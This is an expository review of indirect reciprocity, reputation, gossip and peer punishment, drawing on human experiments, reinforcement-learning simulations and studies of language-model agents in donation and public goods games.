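People respond to reputations. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (2015) cites 16 studies in support of the finding that people help those who help others. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments, including Wedekind and Milinski's *Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (2000), as evidence that a good reputation brings people more help later.

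It is less clear whether people also consider whom a partner refused. Glynatsi and colleagues describe human behaviour as largely consistent with the four principles, but call the evidence mixed on whether people accept a justified refusal as justified. Hilbe and colleagues note that some participants in experiments never help, some always do, and others follow more sophisticated rules.

This variety is itself a problem. If one observer uses image scoring and another uses standing, they will disagree about every agent that refuses to help a defector, even if both saw what happened.

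### When observers disagree

Observers can also disagree about who is good when they use the same rule. The search for the leading eight assumed that everyone always agrees. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) describes this as, in effect, having a central authority that watches everyone and assigns reputations. Without such an authority, each agent keeps its own list of reputations, and one misreading can start a disagreement.

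Take three agents that use stern judging and begin with a good opinion of one another.

| What happens | A's verdict | B's and C's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| B helps C, but A misreads this as a refusal | B is bad | B is good |
| A refuses to help B | A was right to refuse a bad agent | A refused a good agent, so A is bad |
| C refuses to help A | C refused a good agent, so C is bad | C was right to refuse a bad agent |

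A now considers the other two bad, and they consider A bad, although all three followed the rule throughout. Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, calls this the punishment dilemma, in which agents that don't share their judgments struggle to agree whether a refusal was exploitation or punishment.

Suppose that B helps C again and this time A sees it correctly. Under stern judging, A still considers B bad because B helped C, which A considers bad. Under simple standing, helping anyone earns a good reputation, so A would help B at their next meeting, and B and C would think well of A again. Image scoring avoids the dispute because observers don't need an opinion of the recipient. Taking the recipient's reputation into account makes it safe to refuse defectors, but it also lets disagreements spread. Nowak and Sigmund warned in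 1998 that rules based on standing were prone to this.

Hilbe and colleagues tested all of the leading eight rules under private judgement. In one set of simulations, a third of the agents used one of these rules, a third always helped and a third always defected. Each agent saw 90% of the interactions and misread 5% of those it saw. Agents using stern judging ended up assigning reputations at random, so they considered defectors good half of the time. Those using simple standing considered defectors good 31% of the time, because defectors keep refusing to help one another and refusing a bad agent earns a good reputation.

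Hilbe and colleagues then let agents copy more successful strategies. Help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Simple standing, stern judging and two other rules each made up less than 1% of the population over time. Two more reached 24% and 30%. A seventh, called judging, reached 50%, but agents using it considered everyone bad and helped nobody.

Only consistent standing did well, at 89%. It differs from stern judging only when two agents with bad reputations meet. The donor then regains its good reputation by helping, whereas under stern judging it has to refuse. This lets a population return to cooperation after it breaks down. But recovery takes time, during which agents make new mistakes, and the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%.

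Help was worth more in these simulations than in the running game, where the recipient gains only twice what the helper gives up. On the other hand, the agents formed their opinions entirely on their own, without asking each other what had happened. Few people, and few AI agents able to exchange messages, would go long without asking.

### Gossip and shared records

Gossip, in which agents pass on reports about each other's behavior, addresses the disagreement directly. In the example, before refusing B, A could have asked C what happened. C would have told A that B had helped, and the quarrel would not have started.

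Gossip reduces errors, because several observers are less likely to be wrong than one. If three agents each misread 5% of what they see, independently of one another, and adopt the majority's view, they will be wrong only 0.7% of the time. But agreement matters more than accuracy. If all three had wrongly concluded that B was bad, A's refusal would have looked justified to everyone, and only B's reputation would have suffered. B would have lost some help for a while, but could have cleared its name by helping a good agent. A mistake that only one agent makes can do more harm, because it can set off a chain of refusals that each side regards as unprovoked.

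Hilbe and colleagues suggest that rules that fail when agents judge each other privately may sustain full cooperation when agents share and discuss what they know. They cite an experiment by Sommerfeld and colleagues (2007), in which gossip changed people's beliefs and aligned their behaviour even when they had all seen the same interaction.

The theory assumes that agents gossip honestly. Pacheco and colleagues add that an agent can adopt another's verdict only if it trusts that agent's judgement, which is difficult when the two use different rules. Designers can give all their agents the same rule. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025) instead trained agents to learn how to assign reputations to their neighbours without a preset rule.

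A more formal solution is a shared institution, such as a marketplace that publishes one rating for each seller. The institution does not have to punish anyone, since buyers can punish bad sellers by shopping elsewhere, but it brings back some of the central authority that reputation was meant to replace. The rating can be simple. Pacheco and colleagues cite research on online trade in which publishing a seller's detailed history produced no more cooperation than publishing only the latest rating.

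However, publishing the raw facts may not be enough to produce agreement. Hilbe and colleagues observe that people weigh the same information differently even on online platforms, where everyone can see it. If a log records that A refused B, each reader still has to decide whether B deserved it, so the institution has to publish a verdict on that too.

Agents can also make their private judgments of each other less sensitive to mistakes. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) proposes scoring reputation with more grades than good and bad. A single misreading then lowers the score of an agent with a long good record by one step instead of erasing that record.

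### An artificial agent that everyone deals with

*Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) adds an artificial agent to the game as a remedy. The model has 100 agents representing people, who judge one another privately and copy strategies that earn more. Some of their interactions are with the artificial agent, which always discriminates, helping those it considers good and refusing the rest. It could be one widely used chatbot or many copies that share a single set of records, so it never holds conflicting judgments of the same person.

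Without the artificial agent, cooperation was close to zero under simple standing, stern judging and shunning, and moderate at best under image scoring. Under simple standing, cooperation became very common even when only a small share of interactions were with the agent. Under stern judging and shunning, cooperation changed little until that share passed a threshold, and then almost everyone cooperated.

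Pires and Santos attribute this to the artificial agent's ability to distinguish defectors clearly from others. It deals with far more people than any one person does and judges them by how they treated it, so it mostly refuses help to defectors. Defecting is then no longer the most profitable strategy, and human observers also see a wider gap between the reputations of cooperators and defectors. The effect depends on these refusals. An artificial agent that helped everyone reduced cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, because defectors could exploit its help.

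How people judge the artificial agent also matters. Pires and Santos draw on research which found that people judge other people by their intentions but machines mainly by what they do. In the model, people therefore judge the artificial agent by image scoring, which considers only its actions, whichever rule they use for each other. When they judged each other by stern judging, this reduced disagreement, probably because observers agreed on the agent's reputation and so also agreed on anyone who helped or refused it. When people applied stern judging to the agent as well, cooperation still rose, but they disagreed about each other as much as before. Under shunning, disagreement increased along with cooperation, whereas without the agent people had mostly agreed that everyone was bad.

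These results come from equations, with no human participants, and the artificial agent's strategy was fixed by design. Once the artificial agent was refusing to help defectors, most of the population stopped refusing them and helped everyone. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, defectors took over populations that helped everyone, so cooperation might not last long if the artificial agent stopped working or its owner changed its rule.

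## Do AI agents build and use reputations?

The theory of indirect reciprocity assumes that agents already treat others differently depending on whether their record is good or bad. Agents that learn from rewards have to discover that these records matter, and early experiments suggested that such agents usually fail to do so.

### Why learning agents ignored reputations

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten learning agents all the conditions the theory requires. The agents met in random pairs and played the prisoner's dilemma. Each saw its partner's reputation, either 0 or 1, and a central observer updated both reputations by stern judging after every game. The agents used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the total reward that each action brings in each situation and mostly takes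 the action with the highest estimate. Their discount factor was 0.99, so they valued future rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

Evolutionary models, in which agents copy successful strategies, predict 70 to 75% cooperation in a group of this size when the recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up. The Q-learners did hardly better than a comparison group in which every agent always had a bad reputation. Even when the recipient gained ten times what the helper gave up, cooperation reached only about 40%.

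A good reputation helps an agent only once other agents act on it. Early in training, the agents behave more or less at random, so a good reputation brings no extra help, while an agent that defects immediately keeps what it would have given up by helping. All of them therefore learn to defect. After that, an agent that tries cooperating gets a good reputation but no other benefit. Stern judging makes cooperation an equilibrium, but universal defection remains one too, and the learners kept ending up in universal defection.

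Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they added agents that never learn and always help partners with a reputation of 1 and nobody else. When help was worth 5 to the recipient and cost the helper 1, two such agents among ten were enough for the other eight to learn the same strategy. A rough calculation suggests why. A learner has a 2/9 chance of meeting one of the two next, so a good reputation is worth 5 × 2/9, or about 1.1, even if every other learner ignores it. That is slightly more than the cost of helping. With only one fixed agent, a good reputation would be worth 0.56. In the running game, where help is worth 2, more than half of an agent's possible partners would have to respond to its reputation for the benefit to exceed the cost.

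The second remedy changed the rewards. Each agent also received a share of the payoff it would have got by playing against itself, which is higher for an agent that cooperates. This raised cooperation to 75% at most, because nothing in the game defines the label 1 as "good". Some agents learned to help partners labelled 1 and others learned to help partners labelled 0, so the two groups often didn't help each other. The fixed agents' behaviour shows the others which label to treat as good. When Anastassacos and colleagues combined the two remedies, fixed agents had to make up only 5% of the population for cooperation to reach 90%.

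The task became much harder without the central observer. A randomly chosen member of the group now judged each game and earned nothing for judging well. The learners went back to defecting. They cooperated only 30% of the time even when fixed agents made up half the population, and it took both remedies together to reach 80%. In three-quarters of cases, the agents settled on image scoring rather than stern judging, the rule that the observer had used. Image scoring is probably easier to learn because the judge needs to look only at the agent's own action.

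Later work succeeded without fixed agents. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), groups of ten agents simultaneously learned how to rate others and how to use the ratings. Each agent kept a private rating of every other agent, from −1 to 1, starting at 0. Before a game, it adjusted its ratings based on its neighbours' ratings. After the game, it adjusted its rating of its partner based on their last two games together. Training shifted the rating rule towards ratings that helped the agent earn more. Shared standards and cooperation emerged together in a game of giving help and in a small grid world where agents collected coins at each other's expense.

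However, the agreement was partly built in, because the training method also rewards an agent for keeping its ratings close to its neighbours' average. This reward may be an important part of why the method works, since private disagreement does so much damage under most assessment rules.

### Choosing partners with little information

In the partner-selection experiment described earlier, learning agents came to cooperate because every agent's last move was public. Leung, Turrini and colleagues removed that public record in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*. Their 30 agents could still choose whom to play with, but each remembered only the last move that every other agent had made against it. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20%. It rose above 40% when both the choosing agent and the chosen agent learned from the encounter about whom to pick, but exploitation was still the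 most common outcome.

Leung and colleagues then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember what both players did. After about 17,000 training episodes, each made up of several rounds, more than 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation. Every agent started one game per round, so each also watched one game per round on average, in addition to those it played. No agent had a complete record, so this level of cooperation did not require one. In a separate test, agents that could use the public record only 30% of the time reached about 85% mutual cooperation.

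The observers did not pass on judgments or consider whom a player had defected against. This is close to image scoring, which should fail because an agent that refuses to cooperate with a defector damages its own record. With partner choice, an agent can avoid a defector by picking someone else and cooperating with them, so its own last move is still cooperation. It has to choose between cooperating with a defector and damaging its record only when the defector picks it. Reputation and partner choice therefore worked together here, and the result is weak evidence about agents that cannot choose their partners.

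### Language models over generations

Language models have a head start on these learners because their training text is full of people praising, blaming and avoiding one another. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, tests how the models use reputation. Twelve agents running on the same model each wrote down a strategy and then played twelve rounds of a donor game, in which one agent decides how much to give another and can see how that agent has treated others. Six agents survived to the next generation, joined by six new ones that read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes meant this as a simplified picture of companies releasing successive versions of a model.

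According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), cooperation rose over ten generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and declined among GPT-4o agents, while populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents often collapsed. Vallinder and Hughes found that Claude's strategies became more complex with each generation, combining penalties for free riders with incentives to cooperate. Some also took into account how a recipient's own recipients had treated others. GPT-4o's strategies became more suspicious and risk-averse.

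Vallinder and Hughes also ran a version in which donors could spend some of their own resources to take resources away from the recipient. Claude agents used this option sparingly and ended up somewhat better off. Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources.

All the populations had the same access to records, so the records cannot explain why they diverged. Much of the divergence came from the choice of model and from luck, since runs of the same model also diverged depending on the strategies the first generation happened to write. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that backward induction rules out cooperation as an equilibrium because the game had a fixed end. Claude's rising generosity was therefore not simply a selfish investment in a good reputation. All three models date from 2024, so their ranking is weak evidence about current models.

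### Ratings, gossip and cutting ties

In a system called RepuNet, agents write reputations in words. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested it on groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Some agents had descriptions that made them care about the group, and others had ones that made them self-interested. After each meeting, an agent writes a short judgement of its partner with a score from −1 to 1. It then decides whether to gossip about the partner and whether to keep a link to it for future games. The agent also writes down what reputation it thinks it has.

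The groups played three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the energy-saving game, agents decided whether to join a voluntary programme that inconvenienced each member but benefited everyone. In the investment game, a trustee doubled an investor's money and could then break its promise about how to share it. Ren and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table shows the share of cooperative choices over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

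| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Written reputations accounted for most of the effect, and gossip added so little that the difference could be due to chance. One likely reason is that the design let gossip affect links only by making an agent reconsider one it already had. An agent that heard gossip about a stranger could form an opinion but could not create a link. But about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, and praise gives an agent no reason to cut a link. Ren and colleagues contrast this with people, who gossip more about bad behaviour.

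The experiment does not separate the effect of reputations from the effect of the links between agents. Cooperators gathered in dense clusters and left defectors isolated, but Ren and colleagues did not test agents that kept their ratings and met at random. Some of the cooperation may therefore come from cooperators finding one another, as it did among Leung's learners. Probably not all of it does, since clustering alone does not make self-interested agents cooperate.

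The prompts may have contributed too. An agent in the full system has to think about its own reputation after every meeting, while an agent without it never does. That reminder could change a language model's behaviour even if no other agent acted on a rating. A control in which agents wrote about their own reputations but nobody else saw or used any ratings would have measured this effect.

### Gossip when a good name pays and when it doesn't

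Zhu and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the incentive from that of the prompt. Their system, ALIGN, relies on gossip alone. In its main test, agents play a donation game in which a donor who helps loses 1 and the recipient gains 5. No two agents meet twice, so direct reciprocity is impossible, and every donor becomes a recipient in the next round. After each decision, the recipient writes its own message to everyone in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The prompt instructs all agents to maximise their own long-term reward.

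Zhu and colleagues compared these agents with others that had the same instructions for choosing actions but no gossip. Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped, while GPT-4o Mini helped in 36% of rounds and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 8%. With gossip, every model helped in at least 60% of rounds, and five helped in more than 90%. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, which never helped without gossip, helped in 94% and 69% of rounds with it. Gossip also raised earnings in an investment game and in a simulated market.

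The most informative test varied how much the agents valued the future (δ). A donor becomes a recipient one round later, so an agent that helps gives up 1 now and gets back at most 5δ. Helping can be worthwhile only if δ is at least one fifth. The table shows how often six of the models helped when gossip was available.

| Model | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.1 (helping cannot pay) |
|---|---|---|---|
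| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 94% | 90% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 65% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 62% | 50% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 100% | 100% |

DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini acted to protect their reputations only when a good reputation was worth having. They also mostly refused to help when they knew which round was the last, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o Mini responded to gossip just as strongly, helping 36% of the time without it and 99% with it, but the value of a reputation made no difference. The presence of gossip alone seems to have prompted it to be nice.

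RepuNet's main results come from GPT-4o Mini. Its agents may have cooperated because the prompts kept mentioning reputation, not because a bad reputation would have harmed them. Ren and colleagues also tested three other models, which makes the result more general, but the study lacks a control that would separate these explanations. The difference matters if an owner replaces GPT-4o Mini with a model that bases its choices on incentives, because that model will cooperate only where a bad reputation has real consequences.

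Zhu and colleagues also tested how much other parts of ALIGN's prompts contributed to cooperation. Some versions included information about which strategies would be in equilibrium, and all included an instruction to reflect on past rounds. Both helped some of the weaker models, but neither was the main cause of cooperation.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number meant good. The same problem divided the Q-learners, and ordinary language solves it because words like "generous" and "selfish" already have a meaning. Even when they knew what the numbers meant, several models cooperated less than they did under ALIGN. This may help explain why reputation had only a weak effect in CoopEval, where agents saw each new partner's past games but no comments on them.

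Models also differ in what they say about others. Nearly all praised donors who helped them. When a donor refused, the reasoning models criticised the donor about three-quarters of the time, while the chat models mostly reported the refusal neutrally. The next donor still learns of the refusal from a neutral report, but has to decide how to interpret it.

In one test, a malicious newcomer always refused to help and sent no messages. The other agents helped it less and less as its refusals accumulated, though agents running on some models had not completely stopped helping it even after 30 encounters. In another test, a pair of malicious newcomers always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. Agents running on most of the models still earned more than the pair, partly because they compared the gossip with their own experience. False reports are a larger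 problem when one party can control many such accounts.

### A personal record against a group label

Agents may judge one another by group membership as well as by individual reputation. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, October 2026) tested reputation against group membership using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions in which it could also keep points for itself.

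Once giving had a cost, the group's name alone led agents to give only about 2 points more to a member of their own group than to an outsider. Ten rounds of shared history added between 3.5 and 8 points to this gap for eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models, but the agents were mostly imitating the behaviour in that history. When Chen replaced it with a script in which everybody shared equally, the favouritism almost disappeared. When the script showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, all fifteen models also favoured the other group.

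In another script, the groups favoured their own members, but one insider had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. With the group names hidden, eleven of the fifteen models gave more to the generous outsider, by between 1.3 points (GPT-4o) and 8.9 points (GPT-5.6 Terra). The four smallest favoured the stingy insider. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 favoured the outsider by 4.0 and 4.8 points, while Haiku 4.5 treated the two almost equally. When Chen displayed the group names, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o went back to favouring the insider slightly.

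Chen describes this as reputation overriding the group, but the test is closer to direct reciprocity because the insider had been stingy to the agent that was now deciding. A better test of reputation came from a script in which a group member who had done nothing to the agent was caught cheating. On fourteen of the fifteen models, the agent then gave that member none of the ten points. The agents blamed only the cheater and treated the rest of the group much as before.

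These tests show agents using reputations but not building them, because each decision was separate and an agent had no later round in which to benefit from its own generosity. The size of history's effect also depends on the prompt's wording. On GPT-4.1 mini, the effect dropped from 3.8 points to zero when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, although nine stronger models showed a clear effect under every wording. History also had little chance to influence some models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, began every game with an even split and hardly ever departed from it, so there was no favouritism for it to copy. When Chen supplied a biased history, it readily copied the bias.

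### Rewarding good records or excluding bad ones

An agent can use reputations to give more to partners with good records, less to those with bad ones, or both. In *Emergence of Reputation-Based Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2026), Kazuya Horibe, Kenji Itao and Wataru Toyokawa asked which of these protects cooperation. Their agents played a donation game in which they could give any amount, and passed on strategies written in ordinary language from one generation to the next, much as Vallinder and Hughes's agents had. Horibe and colleagues then tested how well the resulting populations withstood free riders.

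According to the summary on lonepatient.top (2026), resistance differed more than tenfold between models. Models varied in how much they rewarded cooperators and how severely they treated defectors, but only strict exclusion of defectors made a population more resistant. This fits how free riding works, since a free rider depends on the help it still receives, and giving cooperators more help does not reduce that.

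The agents mostly arrived at something like image scoring. How closely their behaviour matched one of the leading eight rules did not predict resistance to free riders. By contrast, some of Vallinder and Hughes's Claude agents looked further back than the recipient's own actions. The two findings are compatible if such strategies are rare or if agents write them down without following them consistently. Either way, populations that rely on image scoring penalise the agents that exclude defectors.

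Chen's agents built and used reputations. They gave nothing to a known cheater and rewarded good records. On eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models, an established group member received about 9 of the 10 points and a newcomer about 1. The newcomer had no record, good or bad. Nowak and Sigmund's discriminators give such strangers the benefit of the doubt, but these agents did not.

The agents were also slow to forgive. In another script, two members of the agent's own group took points from it for five rounds while the other members went along with the abuse. Chen then had the offenders apologise, had them return the points, or had the rest of the group reprimand them in public. All three improved the victim's attitude to the group, and the reprimand worked best on fourteen of the fifteen models. None restored the offenders' standing with the victim. Fifteen uneventful rounds after the abuse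 ended, victims running on the stronger models still gave the offenders almost nothing, even if they had returned everything they took. Unlike agents with a bad reputation under the leading eight, these offenders had no way to regain a good one, at least with the victim, and so had no reason to start cooperating again.

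## When does punishment by peers sustain cooperation?

Withholding contributions in the public goods game hurts everyone else in the group, whereas a punisher can fine the free rider alone.

### How large a fine has to be

In the three-agent game, an agent gains 0.5 by keeping its unit, so only an expected fine above 0.5 will deter it. If the others punish half the offences, each fine must exceed 1. A free rider among two contributors ends the round with 2, so if they punish fewer than one offence in four, even a fine of the full 2 would not deter it.

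Punishing also costs the punisher. In many experiments, a participant can spend 1 unit to remove 3 from somebody else. At that rate, a fine of 0.6 costs the punisher 0.2. Egas and Riedl, in *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Demise of Cooperation*, varied the cost and impact of punishment and found that cooperation collapsed when punishing was expensive or did little damage.

Nobody receives the fine, so the group as a whole loses 0.8. A contribution raises the group's total by only 0.5. A fine therefore benefits the group only if it leads the free rider to make at least two extra contributions, and a short game may not leave time for that.

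### Who does the punishing?

Suppose A free rides while B and C contribute. B pays 0.2 to fine A, and A contributes from then on. B and C each get 0.5 more per round, but C is a second-order free rider because it benefits from the fine without having paid for it. Since C earns more than B, agents that copy the most profitable behaviour will drift towards contributing without punishing. Once nobody punishes, A can go back to free riding.

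Repeated play solves part of this problem. Even if A reforms for only one round, B gains 0.5 in that round, so giving up 0.2 to punish A is worthwhile if the chance of another round is above 0.4. Roberts (2013) argues in *When Punishment Pays* that much of the experimental evidence for punishment comes from situations like this, where punishers can expect a net gain. But C still does better than B, so B and C may each wait for the other to punish A.

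B and C can break this deadlock by agreeing to punish only if both take part. Each then loses 0.1. If C backs out, A isn't fined and keeps free riding, so C saves 0.1 but loses 0.5 in the next round. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles modelled a version of this in 2010, in which agents first signal that they are willing to punish, then punish only if enough others have signalled too. In a larger group, however, an agent can again stay out safely if it expects enough others to join without it.

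Another answer is to punish those who fail to punish, known as second-order free riders. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that this can go on forever, since somebody must then punish those who don't punish the non-punishers. The amounts shrink quickly, though. C saved 0.2 by not punishing, so a fine just above 0.2 is enough to make it punish. Imposing that fine costs about 0.07, so an agent that fails to impose it saves only 0.07. The harder problem is seeing who failed to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe a punishment fund that everybody pays into before the game, which exposes non-payers even when nobody has free ridden yet. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* cites an experiment by Traulsen and colleagues in which most participants chose pooled punishment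 if it also covered second-order free riders. However, a fund with a designated punisher is close to a central authority.

Punishing can also benefit the punisher by improving their reputation. In the running example, B comes out ahead if the better reputation brings more than 0.2 in later dealings, for example because others prefer B as a partner. This requires observers to use an assessment rule under which the fine is justified. Dasgupta and Musolesi note that people tend to give more credit to a bystander who punishes than to a victim who does, because the victim's motive may be revenge.

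Paying punishers directly is riskier. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) gave one player $20 to keep or to split equally with a second player. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first, whether or not the first had shared. In some versions, the first player knew the third would earn a bonus for punishing, and these paid punishers undermined cooperation. This is probably because a punisher who earns money from every fine has reason to fine generous players too, so sharing no longer protects them.

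Punishers can gain by excluding a free rider. While A free rides, B and C end each round with 1. If they shut A out and both contribute to their own pool, they get 1.5 each, while A has only its own unit instead of 2. Both gain immediately, so neither has a reason to leave the exclusion to the other. This assumes that two agents can run the pool as well as three and can keep A from benefiting. They could not keep A from benefiting from a clean river, for example. Fehr and Gächter cite a 1989 model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen in which selfish players who can ostracise defectors cooperate in every round of a prisoner's dilemma except the last, even though they know when the game will end.

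### Why neighbours make good punishers

Agents that dealt with the offender or saw the offence know about it without investigating. They also benefit if the offender reforms, because they will meet it again.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes how peers sustain cooperation in fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed themselves, some for centuries. On canals where farmers take water in turn, the next farmer is already waiting at the gate and notices at once if the current one takes too long. Monitoring therefore takes almost no extra effort, and the person doing it is the one with the most to lose.

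Ostrom found that the systems that lasted usually had graduated penalties. A first offence brought a small penalty, which grew with repeated or more serious offences, in some places up to exclusion. In the running game, a first fine of 0.1 would leave a free rider 0.4 ahead, so the deterrent has to come from the larger fines that follow. Starting low does little harm if the offence was accidental or the punisher was mistaken, and it gives the offender less reason to retaliate. It also leaves the offender a way back into the group, which the agents in Chen's experiments never offered. Ostrom's evidence comes from case studies in which successful systems shared several other features, so it cannot show how much graduated penalties contributed by themselves.

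### What people do when they can impose fines

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, set the standard design for laboratory tests. They put 112 students into groups of four. Each round, every student received 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them. Each contributed token returned 0.4 to every member, including the contributor, for whom the net cost was 0.6. Everyone played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the punishment rounds, students saw what each of the others had contributed and could then buy punishment points against them. Each point removed 10% of the target's income for that round. One point cost 1 token and ten cost 30.

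Some groups stayed together and others changed every round. In both cases, participants could not follow an individual from one round to the next, so nobody could build a reputation. They also knew which round was the last. Selfish players should therefore never punish, and so never contribute.

Without punishment, contributions fell over time, as they usually do among people. With punishment, they held steady in changing groups and rose in stable ones. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the members of stable groups contributed all 20 tokens, whereas 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. Language models may not show the same decline without punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that contributions by Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose.

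The fines were large enough to deter free riding. In stable groups, participants who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about 68% of their income for the round. Someone who kept everything while the other three contributed everything would lose about 30 of 44 tokens, far more than the 12 gained by free riding. After being fined, 89% of low contributors in stable groups and 78% in changing groups gave more in the next round.

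Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger. Students who were asked to imagine meeting a free rider after contributing generously themselves rated their anger at a median of 6 out of 7. When they imagined being the free rider, they expected even more anger from others. Anger makes the threat believable, since an angry person will pay to punish without getting anything back. In a further test, people punished even in the last round, although no two participants ever met twice. An AI agent that only maximises its own reward would not punish in that situation, so something else has to make its threat believable.

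All this punishing was expensive at first, and in round 1 groups earned roughly 40% less with punishment than without it. Stable groups were earning more with punishment by round 4, but changing groups only by round 9. In the last round, punishment raised earnings by about 20% in stable groups and 10% in changing groups.

### When the offender can hit back

Fehr and Gächter's participants never learned who had fined them, whereas neighbours usually know who has punished them. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) repeated the design with a third stage, in which participants saw who had punished them and could pay to punish those people in return. The table shows average contributions in the last round, out of 20 tokens.

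| | No punishment | Punishment only | Punishment and retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter, changing groups | 1.9 | 12.3 | not tested |
| Fehr and Gächter, stable groups | 3.2 | 18.2 | not tested |
| Nikiforakis, changing groups | 1.8 | 9.3 | 3.1 |
| Nikiforakis, stable groups | 0.1 | 12.5 | about 3 |

Participants retaliated against only 25% of fines in changing groups and 30% in stable ones. Even that rate makes punishing much less attractive. In the running game, if A retaliates against one fine in four by spending 0.2 to take 0.6 from B, B's expected cost of fining A rises from 0.2 to 0.35. Nikiforakis's participants imposed fewer fines than Fehr and Gächter's, although they had more free riding to punish. The fines were also less effective, as only about 30% of those punished then contributed more. One participant spent most of their earnings from the experiment on 77 punishment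 points, failed to raise the group's contributions, and ended up contributing less.

Groups whose members changed earned less than they did without any punishment in nine of ten rounds, and groups that stayed together earned less in six of ten. The study had only six stable groups, and the "punishment only" figures come from control sessions of twelve people each. But the published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), also reports that cooperation broke down and earnings fell below the level without punishment.

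The design allowed only one reply, so feuds could not develop. Longer games may not help if feuds can develop. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite evolutionary models which suggest that peer punishment is less likely to raise earnings, even in the long run, when players can use it in many ways, including for revenge. Hiding the punisher's identity would prevent targeted retaliation, but it would also prevent anyone from earning a reputation for punishing.

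### When cooperators are the ones who pay

People also punish group members who contribute more than they do. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, and nobody learned who had punished them.

Students punished free riders to a broadly similar extent in all 16 cities. The cities differed far more in how much students punished people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more. Hardly anyone did this in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities students punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. These differences had a large effect on cooperation. In Melbourne, the average contribution was 4.9 tokens without punishment and 14.1 with it, while in Athens it was 6.4 without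 and 5.7 with it. In five of the cities, punishment made no statistically significant difference to contributions.

A fine deters free riding only to the extent that agents can avoid it by contributing. If contributors in the three-agent game still expect to lose 0.3 to fines, the expected fine for free riders must exceed 0.8 to be a deterrent.

Revenge probably explains much of the punishment of cooperators. People who had been punished in one round spent more on punishing cooperators in the next, perhaps because they guessed that cooperators had fined them, though they could not check. Across the 16 cities, contributions were lower where punishment of cooperators was more common (rank correlation −0.90). The correlation does not show which caused the other, but *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) manipulated the level of cooperation and found more punishment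 of cooperators when cooperation was high. Low cooperation is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

Herrmann and colleagues also found that students punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. They conclude that peer punishment and formal law enforcement complement each other. If so, peer punishment may be least reliable in places that lack working institutions and therefore need it most.

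### How often punishment is worth its cost

Each experiment described so far tested one or two versions of the game. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. They varied 14 features, including the number of players (2 to 20) and rounds (1 to 30), and ran each version with and without punishment.

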